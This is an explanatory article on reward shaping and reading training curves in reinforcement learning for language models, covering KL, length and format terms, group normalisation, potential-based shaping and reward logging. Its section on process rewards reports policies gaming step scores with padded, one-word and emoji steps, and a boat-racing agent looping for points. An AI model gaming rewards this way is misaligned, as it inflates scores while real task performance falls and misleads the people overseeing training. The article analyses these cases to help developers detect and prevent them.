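# Reward Shaping and the Reading of Training Curves in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

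## How added rewards enter training and what the curve plots

Reinforcement learning is the stage of language-model training in which the model writes responses, a scorer grades them, and an optimiser makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers usually add shaping terms to the task score to keep the policy near its starting point, keep its answers short or make them easy to grade. A training curve usually plots the average score of each batch against training steps, and that score is often the sum of the task score and the shaping terms.

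Suppose a team trains a model on maths problems. A correct answer earns one point, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) earns another. Over a few hundred steps the average reward climbs from 0.9 to 1.4, and the team has to decide whether the model has improved. The same curve could appear if correct answers rose from 40% to 90% while response lengths stayed the same, or if responses within the limit rose from 50% to 100% while correct answers stayed at 40%.

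The reward in this example appears in *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026). In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which they tested before and after training on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The share of responses over 4,000 tokens fell from 85.6% to 2.1%, and accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. Applying the training reward to those test responses gives an average of 0.70 before training and 1.48 after, so the total more than doubled while accuracy fell. The total alone doesn't show that responses got shorter or that accuracy changed. The accuracy drop deserves some caution because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so five points is fewer than two problems, and accuracy rose by between 0.5 and 3.4 points on four other maths sets.

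### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts, and the policy writes one or more responses, called rollouts, to each prompt. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this writing as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward typically arrives only at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) reports using 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, so each batch average covers 512 responses. With only 32 questions per point on the training curve, neighbouring points can differ by several percentage points merely because some batches contain harder questions.

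A scorer then assigns each rollout a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is a verifier, a program that compares the answer with a known one or runs tests on submitted code. A half-point rise in average reward means different things in the two cases. With a verifier that gives 0 or 1, it means that the share of correct rollouts rose by 50 percentage points. A reward model's scores have no such unit. The training loss in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) depends on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, passed through a sigmoid function, so the zero point is arbitrary. If the sigmoid's output is read as a probability, a lead of 0.5 predicts that a person would prefer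 the higher-scoring response about 62% of the time.

The optimiser then turns scores into advantages, which measure how much better each rollout scored than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, and the advantage's magnitude sets the size of the update. The two common algorithms use different baselines. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) usually trains a value model to predict the reward to expect from each point in a response. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt.

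Standard PPO discourages drift from the starting model by subtracting a penalty from the reward at each token, while standard GRPO adds the penalty to the loss. A curve labelled "reward" may therefore include the penalty in a PPO run but not in a GRPO run.

### The reward as a sum

For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r_{\text{task}}(x,y) + \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

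where each $s_k$ is a shaping term and $w_k$ its weight, negative for a penalty. Fixed weighted sums like this are the usual practice when developers balance several aims, according to Yang and colleagues. Five kinds of term turn up again and again.

| Term | Typical form | Practical reason |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A charge for divergence from a reference model | Keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score sensibly, and keeps its outputs varied |
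| Length | A point for staying under a limit, or a charge that grows beyond it | Long responses cost computation and can ramble |
| Format | A point for putting reasoning and answer in the required places | Lets a program find the answer, and separates it from the reasoning |
| Language | The share of words in the target language | Discourages responses that mix, say, English and Chinese |
| Partial credit | The share of tests that submitted code passes | Gives some signal on problems the policy cannot yet solve outright |

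A shaping term can be worth keeping even if it lowers accuracy. DeepSeek found that its language term slightly lowered performance but kept it because people prefer readable text. Other terms reach their maximum early in training. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites a report from Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open replication, that the format reward typically did so within about 60 steps. A curve that includes such a term rises steeply at the start, partly because the policy is learning the required format.

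Partial credit changes what the task reward measures. An average test pass rate of 0.6 could mean that 60% of the programs work, or that every program passes 60% of its tests and none works.

Some developers avoid the problem by adding little to the task reward. The recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits both the KL penalty and the format reward and rewards only correctness, so the total reward equals the task reward. Most RLHF implementations do include a KL penalty as of 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

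KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the standard definition:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model, which is frozen and usually a copy of the starting checkpoint, gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. It would be zero if both models gave the same probabilities. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.511, so the direction matters.

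The penalty is this number times a coefficient, beta. With beta at 0.05, a value from the experiments in *Secrets of RLHF*, the penalty here is about 0.018. This is small compared with a reward of 1, but it covers a single choice, and the divergences add up over the hundreds or thousands of tokens in a real response.

No one can sum over every possible response, so training code uses the log-ratio of the sampled one. Response A would register 0.588 and response B −1.609, which average to 0.368 under the policy's own probabilities. A single rollout can thus receive a negative charge. Two bits of bookkeeping can also move the plotted penalty when the policy has barely changed. Developers often adjust beta during a run to hold the divergence near a target. And DeepSeek replaced its reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which resets the measured drift to zero. (The penalty also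 changes which policy is optimal, a separate matter from how it plots.)

### What group normalisation does to the sum

GRPO computes the advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This is group normalisation. When the reward is a sum, its effects are easy to miss.

Suppose the team that gives one point for a correct answer and one for a short response samples four rollouts for one problem. Two are correct and short and earn 2 points each. One is correct but long, another is wrong but short, and each of these earns 1. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.58 (dividing by $G-1$), so the advantages are +0.87 for the first two and −0.87 for the other two. The update therefore pushes down the long correct solution with the same weight as the wrong answer. *GDEPO* (2026) derives the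 general result that a correct response can receive a negative advantage under a composite reward. A developer who badly wants short answers may accept this, but the total reward will rise while some correct solutions become less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between rewards. Liu and colleagues show that, with two rollouts, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. If every rollout in a group earns the same total, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, a failure that *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) connects with length penalties in particular. A one-point format bonus that every rollout already earns therefore raises the curve by a full point without changing the update, because the curve plots an average over the batch, while the update depends on differences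 within each group.

The same arithmetic also affects the weights on shaping terms. When no rollout solves a problem, the task reward is identical throughout the group and cancels. Only the weighted shaping term varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. A length bonus weighted at 0.01 then affects the update as much as one weighted at 1.

Experiments roughly support this. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports agent-training runs that used a shaping term whose sum over an episode stays bounded. Varying the term's weight over a tenfold range gave peak advantages of 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and training collapsed at every setting. (That implementation normalised over individual steps rather than whole episodes, which made the effect larger.) Liu and colleagues cut the weight on their length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, and the share of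 over-long AIME responses under GRPO moved by less than half a percentage point. The share clearly rose only when they cut the weight to 0.25.

Some methods normalise each reward separately before adding them together. *Two is better than one* (2026) does this because one of its two rewards otherwise dominated the update through its numerical scale. A term's weight in the reward formula is therefore poor evidence of how much it influenced training.

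### Four numbers that look alike

Training dashboards show the total reward, the task reward on training prompts, the loss, and the score on held-out prompts side by side, and people easily confuse them.

A total reward that never moves usually means something is broken, while a rising total shows that the optimiser is increasing the quantity it optimises. The total doesn't show which term increased. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) plots the reward-model score alongside that score minus the KL penalty, so the gap between the two lines is the penalty for drifting from the reference model. These two lines don't show that average response length was also rising over the same early part of training.

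A curve of the task reward alone on training prompts leaves out the shaping terms. With a verifier, this reward is the share of rollouts marked correct, which is much closer to what the team wants to know, but training settings still affect it. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of its R1-Zero run, and both performance and response length jumped at that step. Filtering prompts also affects the curve. *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only prompts with at least one right and one wrong rollout, so an average over the kept prompts can never reach 0 or 1. The average can stay flat while the policy improves, because a prompt drops out once all its rollouts are correct.

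The loss is the least informative of the four, but the most tempting to rely on for readers used to supervised learning, where a falling loss means better predictions on fixed data. Here the data are fresh rollouts and the advantages are relative. GRPO's objective multiplies each advantage by a ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. Before the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so with one reward per response the objective is just the average advantage, which is zero by construction. A poor policy and an excellent one therefore get the same value, though the gradient is not zero and the policy still learns. DeepSeekMath uses a single update per batch and includes 0.04 times the KL divergence in the loss. Under those settings, the logged loss is essentially the KL curve multiplied by 0.04, and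 it rises as the policy moves away from the reference.

PPO losses can also mislead. *Secrets of RLHF* reports that the training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose while human and GPT-4 judges saw no matching improvement. The paper concludes that neither the loss nor the reward indicates whether PPO is optimising correctly.

The score on held-out prompts is measured on problems the policy did not train on, and it is the only one of the four that can show that improvement carries over to new problems. The strength of this evidence depends on the scorer and on how the team has used the prompts. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), the validation curves show a reward model's scores for responses to new prompts. This tests generalisation but offers little protection against the reward model's own mistakes. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) add in *RLHF Deciphered* that the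 people who judge the finished model may not be the people whose preferences trained the scorer.

A validation score is also weaker evidence when the same prompts are used to choose the checkpoint. In *Autorubric* (2026), the score on 81 validation prompts peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45, while KL divergence stayed bounded and format compliance stayed stable. The researchers chose the step-25 checkpoint because it scored highest of ten. They therefore call its lead over the starting model descriptive, not independent confirmation, since the highest of ten noisy scores is likely to overstate the checkpoint's performance.

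### What counts as a capability gain

As a working definition, a model has gained capability if it solves more problems after training, under fair conditions that do not depend on the shaping terms. The starting and trained models should get the same unseen problems, the same sampling settings, and a token limit generous enough for both, and the marking should accept a correct answer anywhere in the response. DeepSeek's AIME curve for R1-Zero, which rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, is closer to this standard than any plot of its reward, because the reward weighted accuracy and format equally. The AIME curve still depends on a program finding the answer in each response.

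The definition above does not distinguish between kinds of gain. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) asks whether RLHF teaches new skills or only concentrates the model on some of its existing behaviours, and calls the question "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". A model that used to solve a problem once in twenty attempts and now solves it every time has gained by this definition, although it could already solve the problem. Measuring pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct, helps to distinguish new skills from more reliable use of existing ones.

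The token limit at test time can change how much a model appears to improve. Liu and colleagues capped responses at 8,000 tokens in training but gave every model 32,000 at test time and sampled 16 responses per question. A test limit of 4,000 tokens, the length their reward favoured, would have cut off 85.6% of the original model's AIME responses, most of them before they reached an answer, but only about 2% of the trained model's. The same training run would then have looked like a large gain in mathematical ability.

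## Sorting added terms by whether they change the goal

A shaping term can speed up learning without changing which policy has the highest expected reward, or it can change which policy that is, as the bonus for staying under 4,000 tokens does in the maths example. A long correct solution earns no more than a short wrong answer, so the policy gets no extra reward for solving a problem that takes 6,000 tokens. Part of any rise in total reward then reflects progress towards a different goal, and longer training will not remove the difference between the two goals.

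### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of added reward that never changes the best policy. It starts from a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. In text generation, where the state is the text so far, a natural potential would be an estimate of how likely that text is to end in a correct answer. Moving from one state to the next earns

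$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all language-model training frameworks set it to 1, so a reward at the end of a response counts in full no matter how long the response is.

Adding up the discounted terms over a response of $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = [\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

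Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. If the final potential is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on the prompt, so it shifts the returns of all responses to that prompt by the same amount and preserves their order.

With γ = 1, a response that passes through potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 before ending at zero receives shaping rewards of +0.3, +0.2 and −0.7, which add up to −0.2. A response that passes through 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 before ending at zero receives +0.7, −0.6, +0.5 and −0.8, which also add up to −0.2. If a correct answer earns one point, correct responses now score 0.8 and wrong ones −0.2.

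The same cancellation applies from the middle of a response. From a state with potential 0.5, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −0.5 whatever the policy writes next. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps around a loop can still earn positive rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping. With plain bonuses, looping can raise the total. Yang and colleagues cite a boat-racing agent that was rewarded for collecting items and circled a small area to collect the same ones repeatedly, without finishing the race.

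A potential-based term lowers the total reward on a training curve by the average starting potential of the batch's prompts. In GRPO with one summed reward per response, it has no effect on the update, because every rollout for a prompt gets the same shift, which cancels when the group's mean reward is subtracted. It can help only when the algorithm uses rewards at individual steps, as PPO can, so that feedback arrives before the end of the response. With γ = 1, any term described as potential-based should therefore have the same sum for every rollout in a group, which is simple to check.

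Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary without further assumptions about the task. Apart from a positive linear transformation of the reward, such as doubling it, any change that lacks this form may make a worse policy optimal. Such a term therefore has no general guarantee, though it may do no harm on a particular set of prompts.

### The Length Value Model and the conditions

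Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, proposed a potential for language models. Their network predicts from the text so far how much of the response remains, on a scale from −1 (a long way to go) to 0 (finished). With $l$ tokens left, the training target is $-(1-\gamma^l)$. At γ = 0.999, this is −0.632 with 1,000 tokens left and −0.095 with 100 left. The network needs no human labels because the lengths come from finished responses.

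The paper describes two ways to use these predictions in training. A developer can add the length objective to the task objective, which rewards short responses and changes the goal. Or the developer can freeze the network and use it as a potential, set to zero at the end-of-sequence token. A token that cuts the expected remaining length from 1,000 tokens to 100 then earns about half a point, and a token that opens a long digression loses as much, but the sum of these added rewards over a response still depends only on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning with this proposal.

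The guarantee holds only if the final potential is zero, the discounts match, and the potential stays fixed. Ordinary training code can easily violate any of them.

In finite episodes, the final potential must be zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits to Grześ (2017). If the potential keeps its last value instead, shaping can change which response earns more. For example, say a correct response earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and both start from a potential of 0.2. A wrong response that ends at 0.9 gains 0.7 from shaping, and a correct one that ends at 0.3 gains 0.1. The correct response still has the higher total, 1.1 to 0.7. But if the developer multiplies the shaping term by three, the wrong response has the higher total, 2.1 to 1.3. With a final potential of zero, the tripled term would have changed both totals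 by −0.6, and the correct response would have stayed ahead.

This is easy to get wrong for truncated responses, because a response that hits the token limit has no end-of-sequence token. If the code sets the Length Value Model's potential to zero only at that token, the supposedly neutral term penalizes truncation. A response cut off with 1,000 predicted tokens to go scores 0.632 less than it would if its final potential were set to zero.

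*The discounts must match.* The Length Value Model requires a γ below 1 for its own targets, and a developer might use the same γ in the shaping formula while the rest of training uses 1. If the model's predictions are exact, each token then adds $1-\gamma$ to the reward, or 0.001 at γ = 0.999. A 2,000-token response gains two points this way, twice the reward for a correct answer, so a term meant to help responses finish ends up rewarding them for continuing.

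Lowering the discount in both places restores the match but also makes later task rewards worth less. Yang and colleagues note that a discount below 1 creates an implicit preference for short outputs. At 0.999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer is worth 0.82 after 200 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000. Setting both discounts to 1 keeps them matched without creating this preference.

*The potential must stay fixed.* Zhang and colleagues warn that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if training updates the potential together with the policy. The sum telescopes only if each intermediate potential has the same value when the code adds it and when the code subtracts it. If the code adds 0.5 when the response reaches a state, an update then lowers that state's potential to 0.1, and the code subtracts 0.1 when the response leaves, a surplus of 0.4 remains. That surplus depends on the route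 the response took.

A potential that changes over time can still preserve invariance. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a 2012 proof of this by Devlin and Kudenko, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that such results require explicit structure and don't cover arbitrary time-varying bonuses. The terms still cancel if the code records each state's potential on arrival and subtracts that same number on departure.

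Even then, the curve becomes harder to read. Suppose responses shorten from 1,000 tokens to 100 and developers keep retraining the Length Value Model on the new lengths. The shift, $-\Phi(s_0)$, falls from 0.632 to 0.095, so the plotted total drops by about half a point even though the task reward hasn't changed.

### Length, format and KL terms

Outside the formal theory, people use "shaping" more loosely. Yang and colleagues describe it as speeding up learning or biasing behaviour "without substantially altering the optimal policy", but their examples include rewards for length, format and style, which are not guaranteed to meet that condition. A quick test is to add up the term over each of two responses to the same prompt. If the totals differ, the term can change which response ranks higher.

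A fixed length penalty changes the goal. At 0.001 per token, a correct solution of 1,500 tokens scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while a ten-token wrong guess scores −0.01. If the problem has no shorter solution, the wrong guess earns the higher reward. That may be acceptable to a developer who pays for every token, and Zhang and colleagues make the same exception when efficiency is part of the intended goal.

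A format bonus can also change the goal, but often with milder consequences. If the policy can always produce the required layout without losing accuracy, the highest-scoring response is still a correct one. The best policy changes when the layout makes some problems harder to solve, because the choice is then between a well-formatted wrong answer and a correct answer in the wrong format.

Developers also cannot fix these terms by rewriting them as potentials. The last state in text generation contains the whole response, so a bonus for the finished text is the same as a non-zero final potential. Setting that potential to zero would restore the guarantee but would also remove the incentive to be short or well formatted.

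The KL penalty also changes the goal, because its size varies from one response to another. The best policy under the combined objective keeps some of the reference model's tendencies even where they lower task reward.

### How a policy farms credit for steps

Many developers reward progress through a solution as well as the final answer. They usually score each reasoning step with a process reward model. Adding up these scores is risky because the policy controls how many steps it writes.

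Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, using Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and MATH, a set of competition problems. To label steps for the scorer, they had a larger model complete each partial solution eight times and counted the latest step as correct if any completion reached the right answer. A pointless step can easily pass this test because it leaves the problem as solvable as before.

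They then used PPO to maximise the sum of the step scores plus five points for a correct final answer, minus a KL penalty. Six extra steps that score 0.9 each add 5.4 points, more than a correct answer does. Splitting a step raises the reward just as repeating one does. A step worth 0.9 that is split into three short steps scoring 0.9 each earns three times the credit for the same mathematics.

The policy quickly learned to raise its reward by writing much longer responses with many more steps. Rewarding only correct answers had raised accuracy from 24.90% to 30.58%. With the summed step scores added, accuracy was 11.16% after the first of five passes through the data, and performance got worse in later passes. One response, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, opened with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. Its later steps shrank to single words and an emoji, with scores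 between 0.12 and 0.20. The response scored 146.42 points in total, of which at most five could have come from a correct answer.

Other researchers have seen similar behaviour. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that policies add many correct but unnecessary steps, or write very few, without answering more questions correctly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also lists correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

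Rewarding each milestone only once stops this accumulation, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that one-time bonuses can still change which response ranks higher. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) found that they can also produce a rising reward curve without a single correct answer. The study used one AIME problem, whose answer is 117, and defined five milestones worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A second language model read each finished solution and judged which milestones it had reached.

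In one run, the researchers started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned to suppress the correct answer. Its average reward climbed during training to about 0.6, the most that a wrong answer could earn, but none of 128 test samples was correct. The five milestones add up to 0.6, and the answer 118, a near miss that comes from counting the point (0, 0) twice, also had a fixed reward of 0.6. Clay and colleagues interpret the rise as the model relearning the intermediate reasoning, which is plausible, but a policy that always answered 118 would have produced the same average.

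In the same study, partial credit greatly improved the unmodified model's final answers. The model solved the problem in 3.92% of samples before training, 10.2% after training on correct answers alone and 92.2% after training with partial credit. However, the researchers trained and tested it on a single problem, with milestones written specially for that problem.

### Remedies and their limits

Subtracting a penalty for each step does not prevent step farming when a step scores more than the penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, a step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.4 to the reward each time the policy repeats it. Gao and colleagues padded known solutions with nonsense or repeated steps and found that the padded versions still ranked above the originals under a per-step penalty. Standardising the step scores only delayed the damage in training. Accuracy was 29.66% after two passes through the data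 and 12.36% after five.

**Clipping** removes the positive rewards. Gao and colleagues subtract a threshold from each score and set any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 earns nothing and a step that scores 0.15 loses 0.65. Padding with extra steps can no longer raise the total, but each extra step can lower it, so the incentive can shift towards writing very few steps.

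**Taking differences between steps** cancels most of the scores. In Gao and colleagues' Delta method, each step earns its own score minus the next step's score, except that the last step earns nothing and the one before it keeps its full score. The total is therefore the first step's score, which is at most one point, compared with five for a correct answer. Delta is close to potential-based shaping, which would leave only the potential of the prompt. It differs because the policy writes the first step and can gain by making it score well. Each later step also still gets credit for its own score, so the policy still has an incentive to write bland, safe steps.

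Accuracy was 30.30% with clipping, 30.68% with Delta and 31.44% with both, against 30.58% for training on correct answers alone. All three prevented the collapse. The evidence that step scores also improve accuracy over training on correct answers alone is weaker, because each figure has a sampling error of about 0.65 points on the 5,000-problem MATH test set. However, the combined method also beat training on correct answers alone on the study's other models, except on one accuracy measure for one 7-billion-parameter model.

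Another option is to value a solution by its weakest remaining step. Yang and colleagues report that summing step rewards is a primary cause of this kind of exploitation, and that taking the minimum of future rewards substantially reduces it. Adding steps cannot raise the minimum. But as with clipping, a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score.

Rewarding differences in potential doesn't automatically bring the theorem's guarantee. *TACO* (2026) rewards a tool-using model with the difference between two potentials at γ = 1. The paper calls the theorem a soundness argument and claims no end-to-end guarantee, because GRPO normalises the reward over whole responses and the potential only approximates the value of a state.

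**Outcome overrides** give the final answer precedence over partial credit. In Clay and colleagues' scheme, an exact answer always earned 1.0 and any other response earned at most 0.6. They deducted 0.3 for looping without reaching the answer and 0.5 for omitting the final answer box, with a floor of zero. Later milestones earned more because equal rewards might have led the policy to complete three steps and stop.

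An override gives every correct answer a higher reward than any wrong one, but it doesn't ensure that the policy attempts the correct answer. An approach that succeeds half the time and otherwise earns nothing averages 0.5, less than the 0.6 that a reliable near miss earns. Clay and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained models to reproduce a 68-character film quotation and rewarded closeness in spelling, so that one wrong letter lowered the reward by only about 0.015. A model already fine-tuned on the quotation produced fewer exact matches under this reward than under an all-or-nothing one.

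The table sorts the common terms by what their sum over a response depends on.

| Term | What the sum depends on | Does it change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential difference with a fixed potential, matching discount and zero at the end | The prompt | No |
| Potential difference with a non-zero final potential | The prompt and how the response ends | It can, more easily at higher weights |
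| Potential difference with a potential that changes during training | The prompt, if the code subtracts the same values it added | Not if the terms cancel, but the curve's baseline moves |
| Length penalty | The number of tokens | Yes, in favour of shorter responses |
| Format or language bonus | The finished text | It can, when compliance costs accuracy |
| KL penalty | Probabilities under the policy and the reference model | Yes, in favour of staying near the reference model |
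| Summed step scores | The number of steps and their scores | Yes, and extra steps can keep raising the total |
| Clipped step scores | The number of low-scoring steps and how low they score | It can, in favour of fewer steps |
| Delta step scores | The first step's score | It can, but the total effect has an upper limit |
| One-time milestones with an outcome override | The milestones reached and the final answer | Correct answers still score highest, but a safe near miss can beat a risky attempt |

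## Splitting the logged reward into its terms

The formula for a shaping term shows whether the term can change the goal, but not how far it has moved a particular training curve. Measuring that requires logging every term separately during training. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so each term's average is its contribution to the average total reward.

### A ledger for the total

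1. List every term and its weight. This means reading the training code as well as the settings, since a trainer may rescale the score or subtract a KL penalty after the reward functions have run.
2. At each step, log the batch average of every term before and after multiplying it by its weight.
3. Check that the weighted averages add up to the logged total. If they don't, a term is missing or a weight is wrong.
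4. Subtract each weighted average at the start of the period from its value at the end. The differences add up to the change in the total.

Suppose a maths run rewards correct answers with weight 1 and the required format with weight 0.5, and adds a penalty (a negative number) for overlong responses.

| Term | Weight | Average, start | Average, end | Weighted, start | Weighted, end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
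| Accuracy | 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 | +0.02 |
| Format compliance | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.49 | +0.29 |
| Overlength penalty | 1 | −0.20 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.02 | +0.18 |
| Total | | | | 0.30 | 0.79 | +0.49 |

The total more than doubles, but accuracy supplies only 0.02 of the 0.49, or 4%. Format supplies 59% and the shrinking penalty 37%.

Even the 0.02 difference in accuracy may be noise. If each average covers 512 independent rollouts, its standard error is about 0.03. Rollouts for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the real error is probably larger. Averaging over 20 or more steps at each end of the comparison makes small changes easier to detect.

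If a developer changes a weight during the run, the weighted average moves even when behaviour stays the same. The change in a weighted term splits exactly into a part due to behaviour and a part due to the weight:

$$\Delta(w s) = \bar{w}\,\Delta s + \bar{s}\,\Delta w$$

Here $\bar{w}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the midpoints between the start and end values. If the team in the example had cut the format weight from 0.5 to 0.25, format's contribution would have risen only from 0.20 to 0.245. Better compliance would have added 0.2175, and the lower weight would have subtracted 0.1725.

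A single term can also depend on two behaviours. Liu and colleagues tested a length bonus that a response earns only if its answer is also correct. Suppose half the correct answers are short throughout a run, while accuracy rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The average bonus rises from 0.2 to 0.3, which appears in the ledger as a gain of 0.1 from length, although the correct answers got no shorter. It helps to log the raw share of short responses next to the bonus.

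Splitting the reward into its terms doesn't establish why each term changed, either. Part of the 0.02 gain in accuracy could come from better formatting, if the verifier now finds answers it used to miss.

Models can rank differently by total reward than by accuracy. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model had the highest reward in both training and evaluation, but a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model had the highest accuracy. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the two rankings agreed, but accuracy changed only modestly during training while the training reward rose more.

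### What the logged names include

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, does much of this splitting by default. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, TRL logs the average of each reward function separately and applies the weights when it sums them into `reward`. For PPO, where the KL penalty is part of the reward, TRL logs the terms under other names.

The library verl logs a "score" and a "reward" for each response. AgentScope's *trinity.trainer.verl.utils module* adapts verl's metric code and keeps both names. Another library, PSRL, uses the same names, and its guide *RLVR* describes the score as raw task correctness and the reward as the shaped reward. That description is accurate only if the scoring function returns correctness alone. If a developer adds a format bonus inside it, both curves include the bonus.

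| Library | Logged name | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, GRPO | `reward/{function}/mean` | The average of one reward function, before weighting |
| TRL, GRPO | `reward` | The weighted sum of all reward functions, without the KL penalty |
| TRL, GRPO | `kl` | Divergence from the reference model, logged only if beta is not zero |
| TRL, GRPO | `frac_reward_zero_std` | The share of rollouts in groups where every total is the same |
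| TRL, PPO | `objective/scores` | The reward model's score alone |
| TRL, PPO | `objective/rlhf_reward` | The score minus the KL penalty |
| verl | `critic/score/mean` | Whatever the scoring function returns |
| verl | `critic/rewards/mean` | The score after any KL penalty applied in the reward |
| Trinity | `rollout/accuracy/mean` | Accuracy alone |
| Trinity | `rollout/format_score/mean` | Format compliance alone |

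The last two names come from AgentScope's *Monitor Metrics Reference*. Separate curves like these are the most convenient starting point for a ledger.

The same metric name can also change meaning between versions. An older edition of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* defines `reward_std` as the average standard deviation within groups. The newer edition, from around version 1.6, computes it over the full batch, while the training library Swift still averages within groups. Suppose a batch has two prompts, and the policy always solves one and never solves the other. The within-group figure is zero, which correctly shows that GRPO has nothing to learn from the batch. The full-batch figure is about 0.5, which could be mistaken for a useful training signal.

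A short test shows whether a logged reward is weighted in any library, including OpenRLHF. If one reward function is replaced with a constant of 0.25 and given a weight of 2, and the others are set to zero, an unweighted curve will read 0.25 and a weighted one 0.5. Any other value means that the trainer has added or rescaled something. For example, the settings in NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* map scores from the range 0 to 1 onto −1 to 1, so the rise in accuracy from 0.30 to 0.32 would appear as a rise from −0.40 to −0.36, twice as large.

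In a mixed dataset, a TRL reward function can return no value for prompts it doesn't apply to, so its average covers only some of the rollouts. If half the prompts are maths with an average reward of 0.6 and half are coding with an average of 0.4, the overall average is 0.5, but adding the two averages gives 1.0. Each average must first be multiplied by the share of rollouts it covers. Counting those rollouts also helps catch mistakes. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the dataset labels its programming tasks "code" while the reward function looks for "coding", so no programming prompt would earn a reward.

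In a log line that a user posted in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, the format function averaged 1.0, a second function averaged 0.686, and the total reward was 1.686, so both weights were 1. Format supplied 59% of the total. If the format function's maximum is 1, every rollout already followed the required format, and any further rise in the total had to come from the second function.

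### A term's share of the update

A bonus that every response earns in full raises the reward curve without affecting the update. A term that barely shows on the curve can still determine the whole update for a prompt.

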